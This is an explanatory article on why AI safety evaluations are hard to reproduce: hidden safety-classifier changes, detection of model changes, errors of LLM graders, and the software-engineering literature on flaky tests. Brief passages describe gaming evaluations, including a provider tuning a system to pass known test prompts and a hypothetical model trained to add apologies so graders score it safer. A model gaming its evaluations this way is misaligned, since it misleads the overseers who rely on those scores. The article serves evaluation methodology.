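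Sometimes the developer does not know about a change either. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, recall that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak and went unnoticed for weeks. A published version number would not have revealed these faults. Version numbers would make the fourth step less of a problem, but testers would still have to watch for changes themselves.

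### Objections to labelling every change

Developers have to fix safety classifiers quickly. Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe bypasses as soon as it confirms them, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. Freezing its classifiers for the sake of researchers would leave known bypasses unfixed.

Knowing which safety configuration was used would help a later team more than a freeze on changes would. Software companies number even their urgent patches, and an AI developer could do the same for its safety configurations and return the number with every response. A later team still could not rerun the June test, but it would know that the configuration had changed since then. To allow a rerun, the developer would have to keep old classifiers available to selected testers. This seems feasible, because researchers at the US government's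 Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new cybersecurity safeguards around the time of Fable's return.

Another objection is that disclosure helps attackers. Anthropic made a similar argument when it explained why it had hidden the safeguard on AI development. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time, while it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner. The concern is reasonable for a classifier's rules, training data and threshold, any of which could show an attacker where to look for gaps.

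A version number reveals much less. Attackers could use it to decide when to try again, but they can already find out whether a bypass still works by sending one request. An evaluator may need hundreds of requests to discover that a benchmark score has changed. Keeping versions secret therefore hurts evaluators more than attackers. A developer that still saw a risk could publish the version numbers a few weeks late.

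Developers can also disclose how a safety layer affects scores without explaining how it works. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, it put both in one benchmark table. The two models have the same weights. As paddo points out, Anthropic used a footnote to attribute their 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench to the cybersecurity safeguards.

A third objection is that users care about the system as it is now. Someone choosing a product in December would learn more from a new test than from a June score. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) likewise treats safety certificates as "perishable". It recommends that any claim of compliance name the endpoint (the specific service the tester's software contacted) and the test date, and that companies retest on a schedule.

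But people also use old results to compare models tested months apart, and regulators use them to investigate past harm. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Testing the current system could not have shown exactly which version produced the images or which one xAI later deployed to fix the problem, and Ristea and Mavroudis write that both remain unclear.

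### What a checkable record contains

Since evaluators cannot make developers publish version numbers, they have to record enough for later readers to work out what has changed.

| What to record | What it lets a later team do |
|---|---|
| Date and time of each request | Compare the test with the developer's announced changes |
| Exact model name, endpoint, region and type of account | Send requests by the same route |
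| Versions of the harness and any client software | Rule out a change on the tester's side |
| Version of each safety classifier, or "not published" | See whether the safety layer is the same |
| Prompts, system prompt and settings, word for word | Send the same input |
| Every block, with its category and the model that answered instead | Separate a change in blocks from a change in the model |
| Raw answers, and the grader's version and instructions | Mark the old answers again |
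| Results on fixed reference items from the same day | Detect drift between the two dates |

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends most of the entries about the model and the grader. It also recommends checksums of the weights, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the file. Evaluators can compute these for an open-weight model but not for a commercial one.

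The raw answers deserve particular care because nobody can produce them again. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026), an audit of a safety leaderboard for robot-control models, found a defect in the original scoring software. It recommends keeping logs detailed enough for a later team to apply a corrected scoring rule without repeating the runs. Similarly, if a team saves a hosted language model's answers in June, it can regrade them in December with a better grader.

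Fixed reference items are prompts that the tester sends unchanged on every test date. The MMLU questions from June would make a reasonable set. The biology items would probably have shown the August change. The mathematics items should never trigger a block, so a block on one would suggest a fault in the harness or a much broader change to the service. Items that the safety layer blocks only some of the time are also useful, because a small change in the threshold affects them first. The tester has to send each of these repeatedly to measure its block rate reliably.

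If a benchmark score falls while the reference items behave as before, the tester has some reason to look for a cause outside the safety layer. This works only if the reference items resemble the benchmark. The 15 computer-security questions from June asked about concepts, and might have stayed at zero interruptions in July while the new classifier was interrupting debugging.

### Testing whether a service still runs the same model

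Several research groups have built statistical tests for unannounced changes. The tester collects outputs on two dates, then calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the one between them would be if the model had stayed the same.

*You've Changed* (2025) measures linguistic features of the generated texts and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each feature, the test finds the widest gap between two curves, each showing the share of texts that fall below a given value. A gap too wide to be due to chance indicates a different model.

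Tests that compare whole answers need a lot of text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that the test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses about 29,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens per run. Its own method needs only 28 input tokens and 20 output tokens because it reads log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each token.

At that price, the researchers could query 189 endpoints every hour. They compared each set of 24 samples with the next, and reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints run by seven providers. Two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, so customers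 cannot assume a service is stable just because they know which weights the provider started with.

Many services do not reveal log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found a way to get similar sensitivity from the output alone, by using inputs for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. They call these border inputs. If token A leads token B by d in raw score, and no other token is close, the model picks A at temperature T with probability

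P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d / T))

Suppose a small update to the model raises A's lead by 0.01:

| Lead of A over B | P(A) at temperature 1 | P(A) at temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, before the update | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.01, after the update | 50.2% | 99.995% |
| 2.00, before the update | 88.1% | 100% |
| 2.01, after the update | 88.2% | 100% |

At temperature 1, a tester would need a huge number of samples to detect the update with either input. Near temperature 0, the border input goes from producing two tokens about equally often to producing the same one almost every time, while the other input's output shows no visible change. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test grows without limit for almost any small change if the top tokens are tied, and shrinks to zero if one token leads.

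Border inputs are easy to find. The tester sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services that Chauvin and colleagues tried. The tester then samples each border input many times to record how often each token appears, and repeats this on later dates. The researchers ran the method on 131 endpoints. It costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier tests that use only the output.

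Testing with border inputs has two drawbacks for current products. Many of the newest commercial models do not let customers lower the temperature, and at the default setting a border input loses its advantage. Rounding differences that vary with server load can also change the outcome of a near tie, so a busier server might look like a new model. A tester should check how border inputs behave at quiet and busy times before relying on them.

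Frequent testing also produces more false alarms, about 18 a year for a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this with e-values, measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. In the simplest scheme, the tester multiplies the e-values together as they come in and raises an alarm when the product reaches 100. If the system never changes, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the tester keeps watching.

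The public monitoring site AI Stupid Level uses the Page–Hinkley method, which adds up small departures from the past average until their sum crosses a threshold. On December 2, after about 70 days of data, the site reported no sustained decline in Claude Fable 5.1's coding, reasoning or tool use.

Most of these methods were designed to detect changes in a model's ordinary output, but a developer can retune a safety layer without changing that output. If Anthropic retrains its biology classifier, the model will still return the same tokens for random inputs. A border-input test would correctly report no change in the model even if the block rate on biology questions had fallen by more than half. Testers also need to track blocks on reference items. If the blocks change but the ordinary output doesn't, the safety layer is the likely cause.

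A provider could also cheat by learning which prompts a tester uses and tuning the new system to answer them as the old one did, as Ristea and Mavroudis describe. Keeping the test prompts private makes this harder. They also propose cryptographic attestation, in which the provider's infrastructure produces verifiable evidence of what is running. If that evidence covered the safety classifiers and identified each by a hash, a code computed from its files, outsiders could see that a classifier had changed without learning how it works. Attestation would require the provider's cooperation, while anyone with an account can run the statistical tests.

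### What official rules require

Ristea and Mavroudis argue that current AI laws assume that a model's name keeps referring to the same system. They say the EU's AI Act requires providers to document a model's architecture, training and data governance, and also requires risk assessments and continuing audits for high-risk uses and models that pose systemic risk. An audit of Fable 5 in June would have examined a different safety layer from the one customers used in August.

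According to Ristea and Mavroudis's summary, California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification". A retrained classifier might not count, since it leaves the main model's weights unchanged. Yet the July classifier appears to have lowered Fable's score on a software benchmark by about ten points, more than many new model versions gain over their predecessors.

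Guidance for evaluators also leaves a gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends recording whether safeguards were on or off, but that entry would be "on" for every public test of Fable 5 from June to August.

Governments may get more information than the public does. In June Anthropic promised that when it builds new safeguards in response to significant bypasses, it will share them with its US government partners for independent testing. Other evaluators have to rely on the dates of the company's announcements and their own reference items.

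## How the grader adds its own variation and error

Most safety evaluations end with another classifier, a language model that reads each answer and marks it as safe or harmful. This grader can give different verdicts on the same answer, and its owner can update it. A reported harm rate can therefore rise from one month to the next even if the product returns the same answers.

Graders have three separate faults. A grader is inconsistent when it gives different verdicts on the same answer. It is biased when it makes the same mistake every time or errs mostly in one direction. Two graders disagree when they give different verdicts on the same answer, even if each is consistent.

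Suppose a model answers a question about picking locks with a general outline, and a panel of experts judges the answer harmless. A grader is inconsistent if it marks the answer harmful in four runs out of ten. If it marks the answer harmful in all ten, it is biased on this answer, and repeating the test would never reveal the mistake. If a second grader marks the answer harmless in all ten, a tester without the experts' verdict can't tell which grader is right.

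### Different verdicts on the same answer

Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested the grader in aisev, an open-source safety harness from the Japan AI Safety Institute. The harness set neither a temperature nor a seed for its grader, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Items near the pass/fail line got different verdicts in identical runs. In the worst case, the 20 verdicts on a single item split about evenly.

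Setting the temperature to 0 reduced these changes but did not stop them. Tamba made 690 calls, using two providers, three tiers of model and five sampling configurations. Even when the grader could choose only the most probable token, one or two of seven borderline items got different verdicts. Newer Claude models don't accept a temperature setting, so testers who use them as graders can't apply even this partial fix.

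These seven items were borderline cases, so the result does not show that graders change a seventh or more of their verdicts on an ordinary benchmark. If a 500-item benchmark contained seven items that each passed half the time, and the rest were stable, its score would vary with a standard deviation of only about 0.3 percentage points. But if a developer required a model to pass every item before release, a model with those seven unstable items would pass less than 1% of the time.

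Other studies found less variation. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models, all now old, by having them choose the safer of two answers at temperature 0. Most hardly changed their choices when the test was repeated, but Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o changed 3.1% to 5.7% of theirs.

*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how safely models handle conversations about images, using GPT-5 mini to grade the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-5 mini graded the same stored answers from five models three times, and the average scores had standard deviations of only 0.003 to 0.066. This is good evidence that average scores were stable but little evidence about the scores of single answers, because random errors largely cancel in an average. If each score varied with a standard deviation of 0.6, the average of 750 scores would have a standard deviation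 of only about 0.02.

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) measured the stability of both a grader's scores and the ranking they produce. A language model graded answers for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. It graded 30 stored answers five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of an answer's five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. But when the five scores were averaged, the ranking of the answers matched their intended levels of sycophancy equally well at every temperature, with a correlation of about 0.88. This was an easy test because the answers came from only three widely spaced levels. A noisy grader may therefore be good enough to compare two models over many items, but not to decide whether a particular answer is acceptable.

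### Errors that repetition does not reveal

A grader can be consistent because it relies on a superficial feature of the text. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant paired each answer with a copy that differed only by an added apology at the start. The two were equally safe, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time. In a more realistic test comparing answers from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers raised its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. If a developer trained a model to apologise before giving the same harmful details, its safety score could improve.

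Some graders err mostly in one direction. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. Haiku got 4.72% of verdicts wrong, and nearly all of these errors were too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. As Zhu notes, asking the same grader again with the same prompt measures only the randomness of its sampling. Measuring its accuracy requires correct labels.

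*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software that tests for several of these faults separately. It gives a grader exact duplicates of an answer, or versions that have been reformatted, reworded, or rewritten so that the verdict should flip. In one test on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, the researchers edited 16 records of agents' work so that each broke the grading rules. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the 16 violations, while three other graders missed two each. In the opposite test, Opus correctly passed 15 of 16 corrected records and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 12. With so few records, these counts are weak evidence about which grader is better, but they show why a single accuracy figure can hide whether a grader tends to miss violations or to fail acceptable work.

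*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares four established safety graders with 6,642 human labels. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, either directly or with one of four jailbreak methods, and compared the graders' verdicts on the answers with people's. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the graders' average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. For direct requests, one grader was 45% accurate on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate on answers from Gemma 27B.

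The audit tested the four graders on an unusually hard set of answers. People labelled only answers that another grader, StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful, because most of the rest were plain refusals. StrongREJECT had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the set. The audit shows that the four graders are poor at separating real successes from false alarms among flagged answers, and attack researchers usually count every flagged answer as a success. The graders would probably do much better on an ordinary mix of answers, so the audit does not establish that safety graders are close to guessing in general.

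The audit gives inconsistent figures for how often StrongREJECT was right. It reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers, but gives these as 78% and 22%, the reverse of what the counts imply. If the counts are correct, only 22% of the answers StrongREJECT flagged were harmful.

### Disagreement between graders

When nobody has labelled the answers, testers often compare several graders with each other. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) did this for the Canadian AI Safety Institute in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. Six language models graded each answer on six yes-or-no questions, including whether it was safe, whether it was a refusal and whether it contained warnings. One group of answers dealt with advice in regulated fields such as finance and with automated decisions about people, and the other dealt with violence and similar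 obvious harms.

For the English answers about advice, the graders gave the same safety verdict 74% of the time. That sounds fairly good, but graders that mostly give the same label will often agree by chance. Two graders that each mark a random 95% of answers as safe agree on about 90% of them. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

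Alpha is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. For safety verdicts on advice, alpha was −0.04. The graders disagreed 26% of the time, and that alpha implies they would have disagreed about 25% of the time by chance. For safety verdicts on violence, alpha was 0.60, and they disagreed 8% of the time, compared with about 20% by chance. They agreed most on whether an answer about violence was a refusal, where alpha was 0.90.

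Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of "safe". Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe, with the explanation that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. A clearer rule in the grading prompt might have reduced this disagreement. The study has no human labels, so it does not establish whether Haiku or the more lenient graders were right.

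One of the six graders, GPT-4o mini, had also written the answers. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the answers into five other languages, GPT-4o mini gave each answer the same safety verdict in every language. The researchers could not calculate alpha for it, which happens when a grader gives every item the same label. Such a grader is perfectly consistent but can't distinguish safe answers from harmful ones.

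### What an imperfect grader does to a harm rate

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it marks as harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmless. If p is the true share of harmful answers, then on average

observed harm rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 1% of a model's 10,000 answers are harmful, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The grader flags 90 of the 100 harmful answers and 297 (3%) of the 9,900 harmless ones. The observed harm rate is 387 out of 10,000, or 3.87%, which is almost four times the true rate, and more than three-quarters of the flagged answers are harmless.

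The same grader exaggerates low harm rates and understates high ones:

| True harm rate | Observed harm rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00% |
| 0.5% | 3.44% |
| 1% | 3.87% |
| 5% | 7.35% |
| 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 50% | 46.5% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that missed harms and false alarms cancel out when the true rate equals (1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 23.1% here. Safety evaluations of current models usually look for much rarer harms, so false alarms cause more of the error. If a developer halves the true rate from 1% to 0.5%, the observed rate falls by only about a ninth.

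A tester who knows the sensitivity and specificity can run the calculation backwards. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (observed harm rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0087 ÷ 0.87 = 1%, the true rate.

In practice, the tester has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity by having people label a sample of answers, known as a calibration set. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. If o is the observed rate, n the number of answers graded, Se the sensitivity, Sp the specificity, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of harmless and harmful answers in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

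[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

With 200 harmless and 200 harmful answers in the calibration set, the standard error in the example is 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the 1% being estimated. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 harmless answers, so grading another 10,000 answers would hardly reduce it. To bring the standard error down to half a point, people would have to label about 1,900 harmless answers.

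The correction can also give an impossible result. According to *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024), the corrected rate is negative whenever the observed rate is lower than the grader's false-alarm rate. With the same grader, an observed rate of 2.5% would give a corrected rate of −0.6%. The true rate is probably low in that case, but the tester should also check whether the specificity estimate is too low.

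Poor graders make the correction unstable because its last step divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the uncertainty can grow sharply as this divisor approaches zero. For a grader that is right 55% of the time on a balanced set, similar to the results in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the divisor is 0.10, so any error in the observed rate is multiplied by ten.

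A grader with low sensitivity misses defects and so understates their rate, whereas false alarms overstate it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader for customer-transaction agents that found only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present, and concludes that a near-zero rate from such a grader is little evidence of the true rate. Suppose a grader catches 20% of harmful answers and never raises a false alarm. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, the grader has a 55% chance of flagging none in a test of 300 answers.

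The figures in the 1% example are realistic for a recent model on a fairly clear task. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% for GPT-5.4 in judging whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The study then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, noting that this assumes the grader is equally accurate on all of them.

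In safety testing, that assumption is the correction's main weakness. The correction still works if the share of harmful answers changes, but not if the answers become harder to grade. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the graders' accuracy varied with the tested model, the attack and the type of harm. Correcting one model's score with grader error rates measured on another model's answers may therefore introduce a new error.

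Small errors in specificity also add up when a test counts an attack as successful if the grader flags any of many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the audit, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. If a model gives 100 harmless answers and the grader wrongly flags 3% of them independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95%. In one example from the audit, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest once the researchers adjusted for false alarms.

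### Regrading stored answers

A tester can separate the grader's variation from the model's by saving the model's answers and grading them again. The answers are fixed, so any change in the verdicts must come from the grading. For example, grading each saved answer 20 times gives the grader's flip rate over 20 runs.

The tester can then work out how much of an item's total variation comes from each source. Let q(y) be the probability that the grader marks answer y as harmful. The variance of a single verdict is

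variance of q(y) across answers + average of q(y) × (1 − q(y))

Part of the variance in the grader's verdicts comes from differences between the model's answers, and the rest comes from the grader's inconsistency. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are plain refusals, which the grader never flags, and the other half are vague outlines, which it flags 40% of the time. Differences between the answers contribute 0.04 to the variance and the grader's inconsistency contributes 0.12, so three-quarters of the variance comes from the grader. Splitting the variance this way would also show how much the grader contributed to the flips that Larsen found at temperature 0.

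Stored answers also help when a score changes between two dates. In this invented example, a tester has kept the answers from March and September and can still run both versions of the grader:

| | March grader | September grader |
|---|---|---|
| March answers | 3.9% harmful | 5.8% harmful |
| September answers | 4.0% harmful | 6.0% harmful |

The published harm rate rose from 3.9% in March to 6.0% in September, mostly because the grader changed. The September grader gives the March answers a harm rate of 5.8%, so the model has hardly changed. The tester can make this comparison even if the provider has withdrawn the March grader, because it only requires regrading the March answers with the September one.

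A small change in a grader can have this effect. If the specificity in the earlier example fell from 97% to 96%, the observed rate would rise from 3.87% to 4.86%. A tester who corrected the new figure with the old specificity would estimate the true harm rate at 2.1%, and might report that it had doubled. Testers can catch this by running the same set of human-labelled answers through the grader on every test date.

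Developers change their graders too. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra system card that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare the card's scores directly with those in earlier cards. The card therefore includes new scores for some older models alongside Astra's.

When a commercial model is used to regrade a large set of harmful answers, its own safety layer can interfere. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that submitting harmful queries for judgement often led to account suspensions. Dev and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to check their altered test items and switched to GPT-4o mini whenever Gemini returned a safety error. The most harmful items may then be checked by a different model from the rest, so testers should record which model produced each verdict.

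### What majority votes can and cannot repair

A tester can reduce inconsistency by running the grader several times and taking the most common verdict. Whether this improves accuracy depends on how often a single verdict on that answer is right. The table assumes that the runs are independent:

| Chance that one verdict is right | Chance that the majority of five is right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% |
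| 80% | 94% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 1% |

Voting helps with answers that the grader usually judges correctly, but for answers it usually misjudges, the majority will be wrong more often than a single verdict. The score becomes more repeatable in both cases, so a tester could mistake a fixed bias for an accurate measurement.

Using different models as graders should help more, because each might correct the others' mistakes. How much it helps depends on whether they make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, is neutral towards it or contradicts it. The correct label for each was the most common choice of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent graders the panel was worth:

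effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even a thousand graders would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

The panel of nine graders was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single grader on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best grader scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%, because weaker graders outvoted the best one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent graders of the same quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong verdict. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, though they did not always choose the same wrong label.

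Kohli did not test safety verdicts, but the safety studies support the same conclusion. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the graders agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request but were consistently wrong about them. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that carefully chosen panels agreed better with people and reduced, but did not eliminate, sensitivity to features such as apologies. A panel is therefore worth using if a tester has checked it against human labels, but agreement within the panel can't replace that check.

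Taking the majority also hides which answers were close. An answer with a 3–2 vote and one with a 5–0 vote each count as one harmful answer in the score. Tamba recommends that harnesses report the grader's disagreement alongside the score. If they also list the answers with split votes, people can spend their labelling time on those, along with a random sample of the unanimous ones to catch errors that all the graders share.

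## What software engineering found out about flaky tests

A grader that gives different verdicts on the same stored answer is much like a flaky test, which can pass and fail on the same code. Since 2014, researchers have studied in detail how common flaky tests are, what causes them, and how often a flaky failure points to a real fault in the program.

### How tests decide whether a change goes in

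Many software projects use continuous integration (CI), in which a server assembles the program and runs its tests each time a developer submits a change. Engineers call the whole run a build. If every test passes, the developer can merge the change into the shared code. If one fails, the developer normally has to find out why before merging.

Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, explains that Google runs a project's tests before a change is submitted, to decide whether to accept it, and again afterwards, to decide whether the project is ready for release. Every test has to pass both times. When a test that used to pass starts failing after submission, engineers look for the change that broke it.

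Like any regression testing, this procedure needs stable verdicts. Luo, Hariri and colleagues point out in *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014) that developers who see a chance failure can spend a long time looking for a fault in a harmless change. A flaky test can also pass by chance and let in a faulty change, which developers may not notice because they rarely look further when all the tests pass.

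### Five flakes for each real fault

In 2016, about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result, and almost 16% of the company's tests were flaky to some degree. Google's engineers added new flaky tests about as fast as they fixed old ones. About 84% of the changes from passing to failing after submission involved a flaky test.

To see what 84% means for the engineer on duty, suppose that flakes cause f of these transitions and real faults cause b. The flaky share is then

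f ÷ (f + b) = 0.84

so f ÷ b = 0.84 ÷ 0.16 = 5.25, or about five flakes for each real fault. An engineer who investigated every new failure would find nothing wrong with the latest change about five times out of six. The true ratio may be somewhat lower, because a flaky test can also fail for a good reason, and Micco's figure counts every transition that involves one.

An earlier figure from Google is much lower, but it counts failures rather than transitions. Micco had told Luo and colleagues that the company's test system recorded about 1.6 million failures a day, and that flaky tests caused 73,000 of them, or 4.6%. When a real fault breaks a test, the test fails on every run until someone fixes it, which adds many failures but only one transition. A flaky test that fails once and recovers adds one of each. If both figures described the same period, they would be consistent with about 110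 failed runs per real transition. Engineers investigate new failures, so the 84% is the better guide to how often flaky tests mislead them.

Even a low flake rate causes trouble in a large set of tests. Chance failures add up over many tests just as blocks add up over an agent's many calls. For 100 independent tests that each flake on 1.5% of runs, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ = 78%

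A developer who submits a good change would therefore see a failure in almost four builds out of five. Micco says the average Google project has about 1,000 tests, of which 15 would fail in a typical run. For all 1,000 tests to pass in 95% of runs, each could flake only about once in 19,500 runs.

### Larger tests flake more

In 2017 Listfield found that about 63,000 of Google's 4.2 million tests had a flaky run in one week. That is 1.5%, far below Micco's 16%, probably because many flaky tests don't flake in a given week.

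Google's engineers label each test small, medium or large. In that week, 0.5% of the small tests were flaky, 1.6% of the medium ones and 14% of the large ones. The labels are subjective, so Listfield also measured the size of each test's program file and the memory it used. Listfield sorted the tests into about 100 groups by file size, and a straight line explained 82% of the variation in flakiness between groups. For memory the figure was 76%. Both fits use group averages, and predicting whether a particular test will flake is much harder.

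A test's size was more strongly associated with flakiness than the tool it used, although engineers often blame tools such as WebDriver, which controls a web browser. More than 10% of WebDriver tests written in Java were flaky, compared with 1.65% of all tests, but WebDriver tests also tend to be large. Among tests that used similar amounts of memory, the choice of tool usually changed the predicted flake rate by 4 to 5 percentage points, while going from small to large memory use changed it by 8 to 10. Listfield advises engineers to consider what a minimal test would look like before they write a large one.

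### What makes tests flaky

Luo and colleagues looked for the causes of flaky tests in the records of the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts more than 150 open-source projects. They searched the descriptions of past code changes for "intermit" and "flak" and found 486 changes that probably each fixed a different flaky test. They read 201 of these fixes, from 51 projects, and identified the cause in 161.

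In *Understanding Flaky Tests*, Eck, Palomba and colleagues (2019) asked 21 developers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to classify the causes of 200 flaky tests they had fixed. The developers could assign more than one cause to a test, so the Mozilla column below adds up to more than 200.

| Cause | Apache fixes (Luo and colleagues) | Mozilla tests (Eck and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
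| The test does not wait properly for a result | 74 | 52 |
| Parts of the program that run at the same time interfere | 32 | 61 |
| The result depends on the order of the tests | 19 | 22 |
| The test accepts too narrow a range of results | Not a category | 40 |
| The test or the whole set runs out of time | Not a category | 22 |
| The program fails to release memory or other resources | 11 | 14 |
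| Network trouble | 10 | 0 |
| Random numbers | 4 | 3 |
| Rounding of decimal numbers | 3 | 6 |

A test from the database project HBase illustrates the most common cause of flaky tests at Apache. The test started a server, waited two seconds and then checked that the server was online, so it failed whenever the server took longer. The developers removed the flakiness by replacing the fixed delay with a wait of up to three minutes that ended when the server responded. More than half of the fixes in this category used the same method.

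Tests depend on their order when one test leaves behind a file or a changed setting that affects another. Developers usually fixed this by cleaning up between tests.

Tests that accept too narrow a range of results fail on some valid ones. The Mozilla developers considered these tests among the easiest to fix, although in 16% of cases they switched the test off.

Random numbers caused very little of the flakiness in either study. Most of it came from timing, interference and leftover state, which programmers can often remove. Machine learning software may be different. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (Habchi, Haben and colleagues, 2021) cites research on such software in which randomness in the algorithms was the largest source of flaky tests.

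The programming language also seems to matter. Gruber and Lukasczyk (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, examined 876,186 tests from 22,352 projects and found 7,571 flaky ones, or just under 0.9%. Test order caused 59% of these, compared with about 12% of the flaky tests in the classified Apache fixes. Part of the difference may come from the method. Luo and colleagues could find only flaky tests that developers had fixed, whereas running the tests also finds unreported ones.

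### When tests become flaky

Most flaky tests are flaky from the start. Luo and colleagues put the share at 78%, based on each project's history, but they did not run the tests. Lam, Winter and colleagues ran tests for *A Large-Scale Longitudinal Study of Flaky Tests* (2020), using two detection tools on 55 Java projects. One tool shuffles the order of the tests, and the other looks for tests that rely on behaviour the programming language does not guarantee, such as the order in which a program goes through an unordered collection. Such a test may pass for years on Java 7 and then fail on Java 8.

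The tools found 684 potentially flaky tests. Lam and colleagues tried to run each one in the version of the project where it first appeared, and succeeded with 245. Of these, 184 (75%) were already flaky. A team that checked every new or edited test would have caught 85% of the 245. The other 15% became flaky because of a change elsewhere, in some cases tens of thousands of code changes later.

The 75% figure may be too high for flaky tests in general. Nearly two-thirds of the tests would not run in their original version, often because an old software library was no longer available. Those tests are probably older on average, so they had more time to become flaky after being added.

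Even so, the finding supports what some companies already do. Mozilla, for example, runs each new or edited test 15 times before relying on it. Timing matters for repairs too. Lam and colleagues cite Harman and O'Hearn's report on Facebook's bug-finding tool Infer, in which developers fixed over 70% of the bugs they heard about while submitting a change, but almost none of those they heard about after merging it.

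### What flaky tests cost

Companies have published a few estimates of the effects of flaky tests. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research reporting that Microsoft spent about $7.2 million investigating flaky failures in a single product. Google used between 2% and 16% of its testing resources to rerun flaky tests. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues, 2022), a review of 651 academic and industry sources, reports that one in 11 code changes at GitHub in 2020 had at least one failed build because of a flaky test.

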